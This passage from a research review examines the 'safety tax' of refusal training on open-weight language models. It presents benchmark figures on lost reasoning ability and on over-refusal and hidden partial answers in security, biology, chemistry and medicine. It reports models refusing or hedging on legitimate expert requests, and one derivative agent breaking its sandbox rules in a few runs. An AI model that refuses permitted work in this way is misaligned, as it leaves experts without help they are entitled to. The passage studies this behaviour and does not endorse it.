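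*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in two smaller DeepSeek models. After DirectRefusal training, the models spent much less time on the reasoning benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 46.7% to 26.7%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed (52.5% before, 52.7% after). The model seems to have kept its knowledge but become less likely to work through a long problem.

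In a second experiment, the same group tested the effect of the opening words alone. They trained three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model to begin their reasoning about harmful requests with a different fixed sentence, and left the rest of the response untrained. The original model scored 90.4% on MATH-500. The copy trained on "Let's think about safety first" scored 84.0%, the copy trained on a sentence declining to answer for safety reasons scored 75.8%, and the copy trained on a sentence calling the request harmful scored 47.6%. The first copy solved a harmless problem about converting money, but the other two refused, one of them because it must not give financial advice, according to its response.

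So some of what these papers report as lost reasoning may be over-refusal. A model that refuses to do algebra may still be able to do it, but a mathematics benchmark gives a refusal zero, just as it does a wrong answer. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that their tuned models kept repeating stock phrases from the safety data. They think this explains why the models' answers to MATH-500 shared so little wording with the original model's.

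However, short thinking cannot be the only cause. Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment on s1.1-7B, whose average score on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal. It fell nearly as far, to 21.1%, with R1-ACT, a dataset whose responses include reasoning about whether the request is harmful before the refusal. With STAR-1, another dataset of reasoned refusals, it fell to 40.7%.

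Xie and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. To test this, they had s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the results. Rewording raised the average after DirectRefusal from 18.5% to 48.7%, and after R1-ACT from 21.1% to 42.3%, with nearly the same safety. The gain for STAR-1 was only 3.4 points. On s1.1-32B, the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the average from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the reworded ones lowered it only to 60.1%. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to cause much of the damage, but not all of it. The exact figures warrant some caution, because the paper reports 16.4% and 29.0% in two experiments that appear to use the same set-up of 600 unaltered examples.

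Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, propose another cause. They compared the next-token predictions of a small Qwen model with those of a copy instructed to be safe. The predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens of a response, and the difference had faded by about the 30th. So the first few words mostly determine whether the model complies. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of a long refusal the same weight, so most of its adjustments have little to do with whether the model complies and may disturb other abilities.

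Their remedy, OPSA, works on replies that the model writes itself:

1. The model answers a request, harmful or harmless, in its own way.
2. A frozen copy of the model reads the same reply with an extra instruction, to refuse if the request is harmful and to help if it is not.
3. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

Hardly anything changes where the two already agree. The next table shows the effect on five models, in percent. "Score" is an average over mathematics, science and coding, and "harm" is the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks.

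| Model | Score before | Score after SafeChain | Score after OPSA | Harm before | Harm after SafeChain | Harm after OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 49.2 | 40.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 32.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 54.8 | 34.4 | 8.8 |

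Among the Qwen models, the loss of ability from SafeChain shrinks as the model grows, from 12.7 points to none. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that lost no ability also gave more harmful answers than before, so it is weak evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less able. OPSA provides stronger evidence because it cut harmful answers on every model, and only the smallest lost more than about a point.

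### How small the loss can be

A month after Huang and colleagues named the safety tax, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in *RealSafe-R1* that they had avoided it. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write 15,000 refusals with reasoning, then trained five of DeepSeek's smaller models on them. Those models had originally learned to reason from R1's output, so the new examples were in a familiar style. The smallest model's average score barely changed, and the other models' scores rose slightly, from 69.7% to 70.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

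That average makes the method look slightly better than it should because it includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, on which every model improved by 3 to 8 points. Without TruthfulQA, four of the five models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and the fifth gained 1.2. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell at all five sizes, by at most 3.6 points. These losses are small, far below the 31-point loss in the DirectRefusal experiment. However, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 88.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 8.4%.

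SAFEPATH, which trains a model only to produce the sentence "Let's think about safety first", did about as well on ability. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its AIME score but lost 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 3.6 on GPQA. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.4 points on MATH-500 and gained 3.6 on GPQA. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 10.4% in the smaller model and from 37.3% to zero in the larger one.

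These papers' results may differ partly because some researchers trained their models harder than others. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005, as did Xie and colleagues in their main experiments, and each made five passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues used a tenth of that rate and a single pass. Xie and colleagues also found some support for this explanation when they trained only a small set of added weights, at a fifth of their usual rate, on the reworded DirectRefusal data. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. The researchers changed the rate and the number of trained weights together, so the result doesn't show how much each change mattered. It does show that safe responses can increase greatly without lowering the reasoning average.

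Sun and colleagues attack the problem with geometry. At each step of training they compute two gradients, which are directions of change in the weights: g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the two conflict, their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, and a step towards safety is also a step away from good reasoning. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r

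Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The model still moves towards safety along the second weight but no longer moves against g_r along the first. The guarantee is exact only for vanishingly small steps. For larger steps, Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining tax that grows with the square of the learning rate, so multiplying the rate by ten raises the limit a hundredfold if all else is equal.

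Their method changed the average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge from 45.9% to 47.4% in DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 64.8% in the 7-billion one, and from 73.4% to 73.8% in the 14-billion one. They describe the loss of ability from safety tuning as effectively eliminated, which is nearly right, but the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

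Their comparison runs help answer the question that Huang and colleagues left open. Two standard forms of reinforcement learning, with a plain reward for safe responses, lowered the three models' scores by 0.9 to 3.8 points, much less than five passes of training on short refusals did.

All of these 2026 experiments used models from 2025, most of them small, so we don't know how a system on the scale of Kimi K3 would respond. Size alone does not prevent a loss of ability, since the 32-billion-parameter models lost a great deal when the training was crude. Developers sometimes accept a loss knowingly. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), on a small Meta model, says that the final stage of tuning traded benchmark performance for safety and "self-identification". Because the trade served both aims, it is unclear how much of the loss was due to safety.

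### Do less-restricted models make better security agents?

Many experts care more about whether a model can do their job than about how well it does contest mathematics. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four open-weight models with less-restricted derivatives, which are copies that third parties had altered to refuse less. Each model worked as an agent, reading files and running tools over many steps in a sealed environment.

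The 30 tasks used small programs with planted flaws, and the work was authorised throughout. An agent had to find a flaw, work out whether an attacker could reach it, produce evidence that it could be triggered, confirm that a patch worked, or write a report for the people who would fix it. Automatic checks decided whether it had succeeded. With five runs per task, each model made 150 attempts. David and Gervais also gave every model 12 ordinary coding tasks with no security content, such as diagnosing a failed test, for 60 more attempts. Success rates were as follows:

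| Model | Security: official | Security: derivative | Ordinary coding: official | Ordinary coding: derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

In the security tests of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, the 31-billion-parameter derivative succeeded 21 times and the official model once. This gap may be weaker evidence for the critics of safety tuning than it looks, because the official model did not visibly refuse in any of its 150 runs, and David and Gervais found no run in which it had held back an action. In one typical failure it read the right file, wrote a plausible report and named the wrong function. Telling it that the task was local, authorised and defensive did not help, and it then failed all 150 attempts.

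Hidden refusals, where a model gives a weak answer instead of declining, are unlikely to explain the derivative's lead, because that lead was even larger on ordinary coding tasks, which no refusal policy covers. Either safety tuning has damaged Gemma's coding in general, or the official model and the derivative differ in some way unrelated to safety.

The software around the models gives some reason to suspect the second. An early version accepted tool commands in only one exact format, and all 50 of the official 31B model's runs ended in tool failures, compared with one of the derivative's 50. David and Gervais removed those failures by making the software less strict, but the official model still solved none of the same tasks. It is hard to believe that the test measures only ability when a 31-billion-parameter model fails all 60 attempts at simple coding work.

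In the other two pairs, fewer refusals did not mean better work. The Qwen derivative did slightly worse than the official model, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The Llama derivative could barely use the tools. Of its 150 runs, 124 ended in tool failures, compared with 35 for the official model. Altering it, or converting it to run on ordinary computers, seems to have broken something besides its refusals. Neither Gemma derivative ever produced valid evidence that a flaw could be triggered or confirmed that a patch worked, and the smaller one broke the rules of the sealed environment in 5.3% of its security runs.

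David and Gervais attribute weaker security work to safety tuning only if four conditions hold. The derivative model must succeed more often than the official one. The official model must refuse more, hold back more, or leave out more of the security work. The losses must come at steps that the security work requires, and ordinary coding must show no comparable gap between the two models. Gemma clearly fails the last condition because it shows a comparable gap in ordinary coding, and David and Gervais conclude that their data do not show an effect specific to security.

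### Finding a fair comparison

Comparing an official model with a less-restricted derivative is the obvious test, because anyone can download both, but it can mislead in either direction. Altering the model may have harmed it, as probably happened with Llama, or the person who altered it may have added training that improved it. Removing refusals also doesn't necessarily restore other abilities that safety tuning reduced. If safety tuning had lowered a model's mathematics score by ten points, a copy with its refusals removed could still have the lower score, and the two would look as though safety tuning had done no harm.

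Other candidates also have problems. A base model lacks all the later training, not just the safety part. Huang and colleagues added refusals to a finished model, which shows what that extra training does, but a developer who mixes in safety examples from the start may get a different result. A helpful-only model, such as OpenAI's unreleased versions of gpt-oss-120b, would come closer.

To isolate the effect, researchers would start with one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through its training. They would train one copy on a full set of data and another on the same set with the safety examples replaced by harmless ones, so that both get the same amount of training. They would repeat both runs with several random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance details, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the copies then differed on mathematics or on David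 and Gervais' tasks, the safety examples would be the only plausible reason.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a set of open models and their training data, compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model, one trained on the full set of example answers and the other on the same set without the safety data. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1% to 74.7%. On the 11 other tests, the average was 57.1% with the safety data and 56.5% without it, and no single score changed by more than 1.9 points. The model with safety data did slightly worse at mathematics (31.5% against 32.6% on the MATH benchmark) and slightly better at coding and at following precise instructions. Differences of this size on one test could be chance. Five runs of the full recipe with different random seeds gave overall averages between 59.8% and 60.1%.

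This is the best evidence on how developers actually build assistants, and it shows about zero loss of general ability. Such a loss is therefore a weak reason to leave refusals out of public weights, unless the developer has added them carelessly at the end. The comparison is imperfect because the developers did not replace the examples they removed, and the copy trained without them still had a fairly high safety score. That may be because GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written many of the remaining answers and passed on some of their refusals, as ChatGPT did to the models that Hartford complained about. The experiment also covers only one stage of training, on a model that does not reason at length. The large losses occurred in reasoning models, and none of these studies ran the same controlled comparison on one.

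## How often experts are refused or given weaker answers

Careful safety tuning seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly, so the case against it rests mainly on how often models refuse experts or tell them less than they could. Almost every published rate comes from prompts that researchers wrote or generated to test this. These prompts show which requests a model refuses, but not how often a professional would be refused in a normal week of work. The best record of real requests is in computer security, and it comes from students.

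### Real requests from a cyber-defence contest

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 12.2% of the student teams' requests, which came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. This rate is an average across three models from 2024. The two hosted models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused 19.5% and 10.2% of requests, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B, the only open-weight model, refused 6.6%.

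Refusal rates varied more by task than by model. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for reading logs. These figures pool the three models, so they do not give Llama's own refusal rate for malware analysis.

The models also refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven words common in attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. To test whether the words themselves triggered refusals, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given only the attack words and any claim of authorisation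 scored 0.572, while one given an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole request, scored 0.827.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, not to a list of words. That fits how refusal training works, but the eleven words were also too rare to predict most of the 291 refusals, whatever caused them. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the words.

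An expert who is refused will naturally explain who she is. In the contest, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as by saying the writer was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack because attackers often make them falsely. A more ordinary explanation is that people mention their authority mainly when their request sounds bad.

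To test whether the claim of authority itself led to refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused requests without the claim but with the same technical content. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is some evidence that the claim made refusals more likely, but a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so resending the refused requests unchanged would probably have lowered the rate too. The paper reports no such rerun. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authority, is even weaker evidence, because the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

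The counts are also rough, because the researchers found refusals by searching responses for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A good analysis of a suspicious file might contain either phrase, which could inflate the rate for malware work in particular. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they counted 35% as refusals, while the search had flagged 50%. The researchers therefore call their rates upper bounds. That is fair for outright refusals, but the search would have missed vague answers that contained none of the phrases.

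Nobody seems to have repeated the contest study with an open-weight model from 2026. The official Gemma 4 31B never visibly refused David and Gervais' security tasks, but GPT-OSS-20B often refused the prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues had labelled harmless. A defender's experience may therefore depend a great deal on which open-weight model her employer has approved.

### Prompts written to provoke refusals

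For most other kinds of request, the evidence comes from over-refusal tests. XSTest's safe prompts fall into ten types, and a typical one is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *OR-Bench* (2024) is a larger test of the same kind, with 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, including 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

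A model's refusal rate depends heavily on which set of prompts is used to test it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 15% of XSTest prompts, 1% of ordinary OR-Bench prompts and 22% of hard OR-Bench prompts, in samples of 100 English prompts each. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) helps explain the difference between the two OR-Bench results. In two open-weight models, the ordinary prompts produced internal activity close to that for plainly harmless requests, while the hard ones produced activity closer to that for harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's safe prompts and Qwen2.5 7B only 0.44%. It also warns that a model that seems well judged on one test may refuse heavily on another.

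These tests also give conflicting results on whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a biology benchmark, cites this result as a sign that safety tuning causes persistent over-refusal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such link among 72 models given instructions for a care robot (a rank correlation of −0.10, where zero means no relation). Those models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average.

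These rates are hard to apply to working experts. *CLINIC* (2025), a test for medical models, creates some of its prompts by giving a language model a clinical passage and asking for five questions that sound alarming but are medically safe. The instructions suggest using figures of speech ("kill the pain") and real clinical subjects, such as managing suicidal thoughts. A model that recognizes "kill the pain" as harmless may still refuse a malware analyst, whose request overlaps with an attacker's in substance as well as wording, so a good score on XSTest is little evidence that the model will help her.

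### Answers that say less

To catch replies that comply but leave things out, Yoon and colleagues compare whole answers. They take an official open-weight model and a less-restricted derivative of it, put the same over-refusal prompt to both, and ask a third model, GPT-5-mini, which answer is more helpful. For a language L, they define the Safety Cost as

Cost(L) = P(derivative's answer preferred to official model's answer | L)

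If the two models were equally helpful, the Safety Cost would be 50%. A figure of 30% does not mean that users lose 30% of anything. It means that the judge favoured the official model on balance. The researchers used 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, translated into other languages. The averages over the three sets are as follows, with Qwen3 in its mode without long reasoning:

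| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Yoon and colleagues emphasise the gap between languages. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the derivative won considerably more often outside English. Llama showed almost no gap. For Qwen3, the derivative won more often in English, and they argue that this is because Qwen3's safety tuning barely takes effect in other languages.

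The results in the English column count against the critics of safety tuning. These prompts are supposed to expose the weaknesses of a safety-tuned model, yet the judge clearly preferred the derivative only for Qwen3. Someone who switched from the official Gemma to this derivative of it would usually have got a worse answer, even to questions that sound dangerous.

Refusals explain only some of the losses. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Gemma refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, and its Safety Cost rose by almost the same amount, from 24% to 54%. On the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, its refusal rate was only 5 points higher in Korean than in English, but its Safety Cost rose from 7.5% to 33%. Most of that increase must come from prompts that the official model answered.

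When both models answered, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to classify the judge's reasons for preferring one reply. The most common reasons were that it gave more usable steps or examples, or covered more of the subject. The researchers conclude that safety tuning suppresses depth and precision. That may go too far, because the classification as they describe it covers every pair in which both models complied, including those the official model won. Their example of a hidden loss is also mild. Asked how to test security cameras, the official Qwen2.5 gave a ten-step list that showed no sign of caution, and the derivative gave fourteen steps, adding steps such as checking the alarm connection and keeping records.

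The judge has its own biases. It is instructed to prefer whichever answer gives more of what the user asked for, to ignore policy, and not to reward refusals or moralising. This suits a measure of helpfulness, but a warning that a chemist would find useful may earn no credit. When the official Llama refused a question about the history of homemade explosives, the judge rated the derivative's reply far better despite identifying several factual errors in it. Answer length can also affect the ratings. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers of similar length, Gemma's gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 to 13.3 points, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, agreed with the judge on the better answer 88% to 93% of the time when neither called a tie. They had experience of rating text but did not take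 part as experts in security or medicine, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether a specialist would find the extra detail correct.

The derivatives can also bias the result, mostly by understating how much safety tuning hurts experts, because altering a model may damage it. On a multilingual test of general ability, the altered Gemma and Qwen3 each scored almost 4 points below the official versions, while the altered Llama and Qwen2.5 lost less than a point.

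The researchers therefore also ran something close to the controlled comparison proposed in the last section. They trained two copies of the Qwen3 8B base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 ordinary examples, and the other copy received 20,000 English safety examples chosen using the Olmo 3 recipe. On over-refusal prompts in English, the judge preferred the copy without safety data 57.9% of the time, which is a real but modest loss from the safety data. In four other languages the figure averaged 41.6%, so the judge usually preferred the copy with safety data. The figure should have been near 50% if the English safety examples had no effect in those languages, so they may also have taught the model something useful about answering.

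### Biology

For biologists, the best measurements of open-weight models come from Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks and made three versions of each, changing little but the target protein. In one task, the model must plan a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign version names a human protein, the borderline version one from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. All three keep the framing of legitimate research. Fifteen further prompts ask openly for something harmful, so that any well-adjusted model should refuse them. Each model received every prompt five times. The open-weight models refused as follows:

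| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 14.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

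Eight of the nine models almost never refused a biologist with an ordinary target. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 also answered nearly all the openly harmful prompts. Nemotron and GLM-5, by contrast, refused most of the openly harmful prompts but almost none of the benign ones. They also answered more than nine in ten dual-use prompts, which matters to anyone who studies dangerous pathogens to treat the diseases they cause.

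Kimi K2.6 is an earlier relative of Kimi K3, the model behind the political dispute of July 2026. It refused nine out of ten requests about ordinary human proteins, so it would be close to useless for this work. However, Weidener and colleagues tested every model through an online service, and a filter there may have caused some of the refusals. A laboratory that ran the weights itself could get fewer refusals.

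Hosted models varied as widely. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the benign prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.8%, GPT-5.5 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 76.6%, though much of Claude's figure seems to come from a filter around the model. Weidener and colleagues cite an older test that found a similar spread on questions about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of those questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

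Here too, a model that rarely refuses can still give weaker answers. Across all 19 models, 20.0% of responses to the benign prompts were refusals, and another 18.0% hedged and left out something of substance or steered the user to a different task. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the dual-use prompts but gave only partial help with 36.2% of them. A panel of other language models made these judgments, which cannot show whether R1 withheld help or was unable to give more.

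Small refusal rates also add up when a model works as an agent, because one refused step in a chain of design tasks may stop the whole job. If each step independently carried MiniMax's 6% refusal rate on benign requests, a ten-step job would finish only 0.94¹⁰ = 54% of the time. Real refusals probably cluster on certain tasks, so some jobs would nearly always finish and others hardly ever. In ABLE, an earlier test of agents that use protein-design software, three of the six models refused every task.

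A model's standing instructions can change these rates greatly. Weidener and colleagues gave five of the models 36 of the prompts under four different sets of instructions. Refusal rates for the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. For the other three, which included the open-weight Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1, they varied by between 27 and 87 points, mainly under instructions to refuse if in doubt. An operator can evidently make a permissive open-weight model much stricter with a few sentences, which lends some support to Hartford's idea that deployers should add the limits they want.

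The prompts came from templates filled in from protein databases. They involve real targets and realistic tasks, so they are closer to a biologist's daily work than "kill the pain" is to a doctor's. But they cover only protein design, not growing viruses or handling samples.

### Chemistry and medicine

There is less evidence about chemists. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked models how to make 282 molecules, 50 of them benign and the rest drugs, poisons, explosives and other restricted substances. The only open-weight model tested was DeepSeek V4 Flash. It refused none of the benign requests and almost none of the others, including only 1% of those for chemical weapons, so chemists can get answers from it, but so can everyone else.

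Some hosted models in the same test refused chemists' benign requests much more often. Depending on how long the models reasoned, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused 92% to 96% of these requests, Claude Fable 5 refused 26% to 39%, and GPT-5.5 refused 3% to 7%. Several others, including Claude Opus 5, refused none. Fable 5 also declined 38 to 75 of 800 questions about basic properties of molecules, such as weight or number of rings. Most of the questions it declined were about large biological molecules.

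Kimi K2.6 was not in the refusal test, but it correctly answered 99% of those basic questions about molecular weight and all of those about rings, so it cannot have refused many. Yet it had refused nearly every benign protein-design task. Its refusals seem to depend on the subject or on how practical the request is, and a chemist and a biologist could reasonably form opposite opinions of it.

Outright refusals look rare in medicine, but the figures come from hosted models. *HealMed* (2026) asked four of these models open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers from each model per language. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall, with its highest rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash none. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested whether models would follow altered medical evidence. It found no refusals in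 a random sample of 1,600 answers, although some questions were potentially hazardous. Comparable rates are missing for current open-weight models on questions that clinicians have actually asked.

Medical benchmark questions also rarely cover the subjects that models tend to refuse. A model has no reason to refuse a question about treating pneumonia, but a poisons specialist asks about lethal doses. And *HealMed* counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, uses a much wider definition, which includes replies that change the subject. If a therapist asked about a patient's suicidal thoughts and got a helpline number, only the wider definition would count that as a refusal.

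## Whether refusal training can be made more precise

In the protein-design tests, Nemotron 3 Super refused most of the openly harmful prompts and almost none of the benign ones, while Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all of both. Supporters of trained refusals can therefore argue that over-refusal comes from poor training, and that a more careful developer could protect against misuse without turning experts away. Recent experiments support much of this argument, but it fails when an expert and a misuser send the same prompt.

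### Rewarding the most helpful answer within policy

Older safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this approach can be with a question that a fireworks crew might ask, about the electrical set-up for igniting a small charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a hosted model trained in the older way, answered in full, with figures. When the researchers reworded the question to sound slightly more suspicious but still asked for the same information, o3 refused outright.

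Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the safety of the answer instead of the request. A reasoning model that is given the relevant policy writes the first training examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward is the answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, and a borderline violation lowers the safety score without reducing it to zero. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by offering good alternatives and explaining a refusal clearly. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a general one scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.3 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer.

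OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. The model still refuses users who state a harmful purpose.

GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks figures, but it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. A licensed crew would still have got less help from GPT-5 than from o3.

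Yuan and colleagues made two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored more than a point higher than the other version on malicious prompts but only slightly higher on benign and dual-use ones. On another 620 prompts about biological risk, it was as safe as the other version and about half a point more helpful.

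The helpfulness averages leave out every answer graded unsafe, which makes the method look better than it would to an expert. If the grader marked the older model's full answer to the fireworks crew as unsafe, that answer was left out of the average, so losing it did not count against the new method. Human reviewers avoided this problem by comparing all the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other's. But OpenAI chose these reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and the results combine benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, so they don't show what a specialist would have preferred.

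*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, tested the idea on 20 hosted and open-weight models. It used 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. For dual-use requests, the judge rated 58.1% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52.1% of direct answers. When a model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that task concretely, only 18.7% of answers were rated unsafe.

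This kind of substitution would suit some experts well. The security analyst who asks how a malicious program survives a restart, for example, may only need to find and remove the program. But no safer task would serve the fireworks crew, which needs the figures.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model answers safely. Uppaal and colleagues phrased each dual-use request in five ways. On average, models answered all five versions safely for 53.2% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21.4%. For the remaining 25.4%, safety depended on the phrasing. Better training could probably remove some of these failures. When the researchers showed GPT-5.4, a hosted model, the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how to handle them, it often correctly replied that it should limit its answer or refuse.

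Safe completions also seem to be rare in some settings. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read both images and text, found that the GPT-5 family gave them most often, at an average rate of 7.9%. The rate for Qwen models was 3% to 4%.

Part of the disagreement over general answers is about what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's policy treats most of them as safe, but the judge in *OpenSafeIntent* often did not. On dual-use prompts, that judge's harm ratings differed from people's by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while people's ratings differed from one another's by 0.56. Harm was also difficult to judge in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, where two judge models' ratings were almost perfectly correlated for over-refusal (0.990) but only weakly correlated for harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356). We can therefore be more confident about how often a model over-refuses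 than about how harmful its partial answers are.

### Training on reasons without the refusal

A refusal in a training set usually opens with a stock sentence, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the opening from the reason. They trained copies of four open-weight base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. For the harmful requests, one copy of each model learned both parts, another only the opening, and a third only the reason.

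When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama copy trained only on the reasons in refusals gave a warning that this was illegal and dangerous, with no instructions, but it explained how to blow up a balloon. The copy trained on the openings of refusals as well as the reasons refused both requests.

The table compares these two kinds of training, in percent. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and a similar collection, OKTest, and evasive answers count as refusals. The harmful ones come from a test called MaliciousInstruct.

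| Model | Harmless refused: opening and reason | Harmless refused: reason only | Harmful answered: opening and reason | Harmful answered: reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 35 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 32 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 29 | 2 | 3 |

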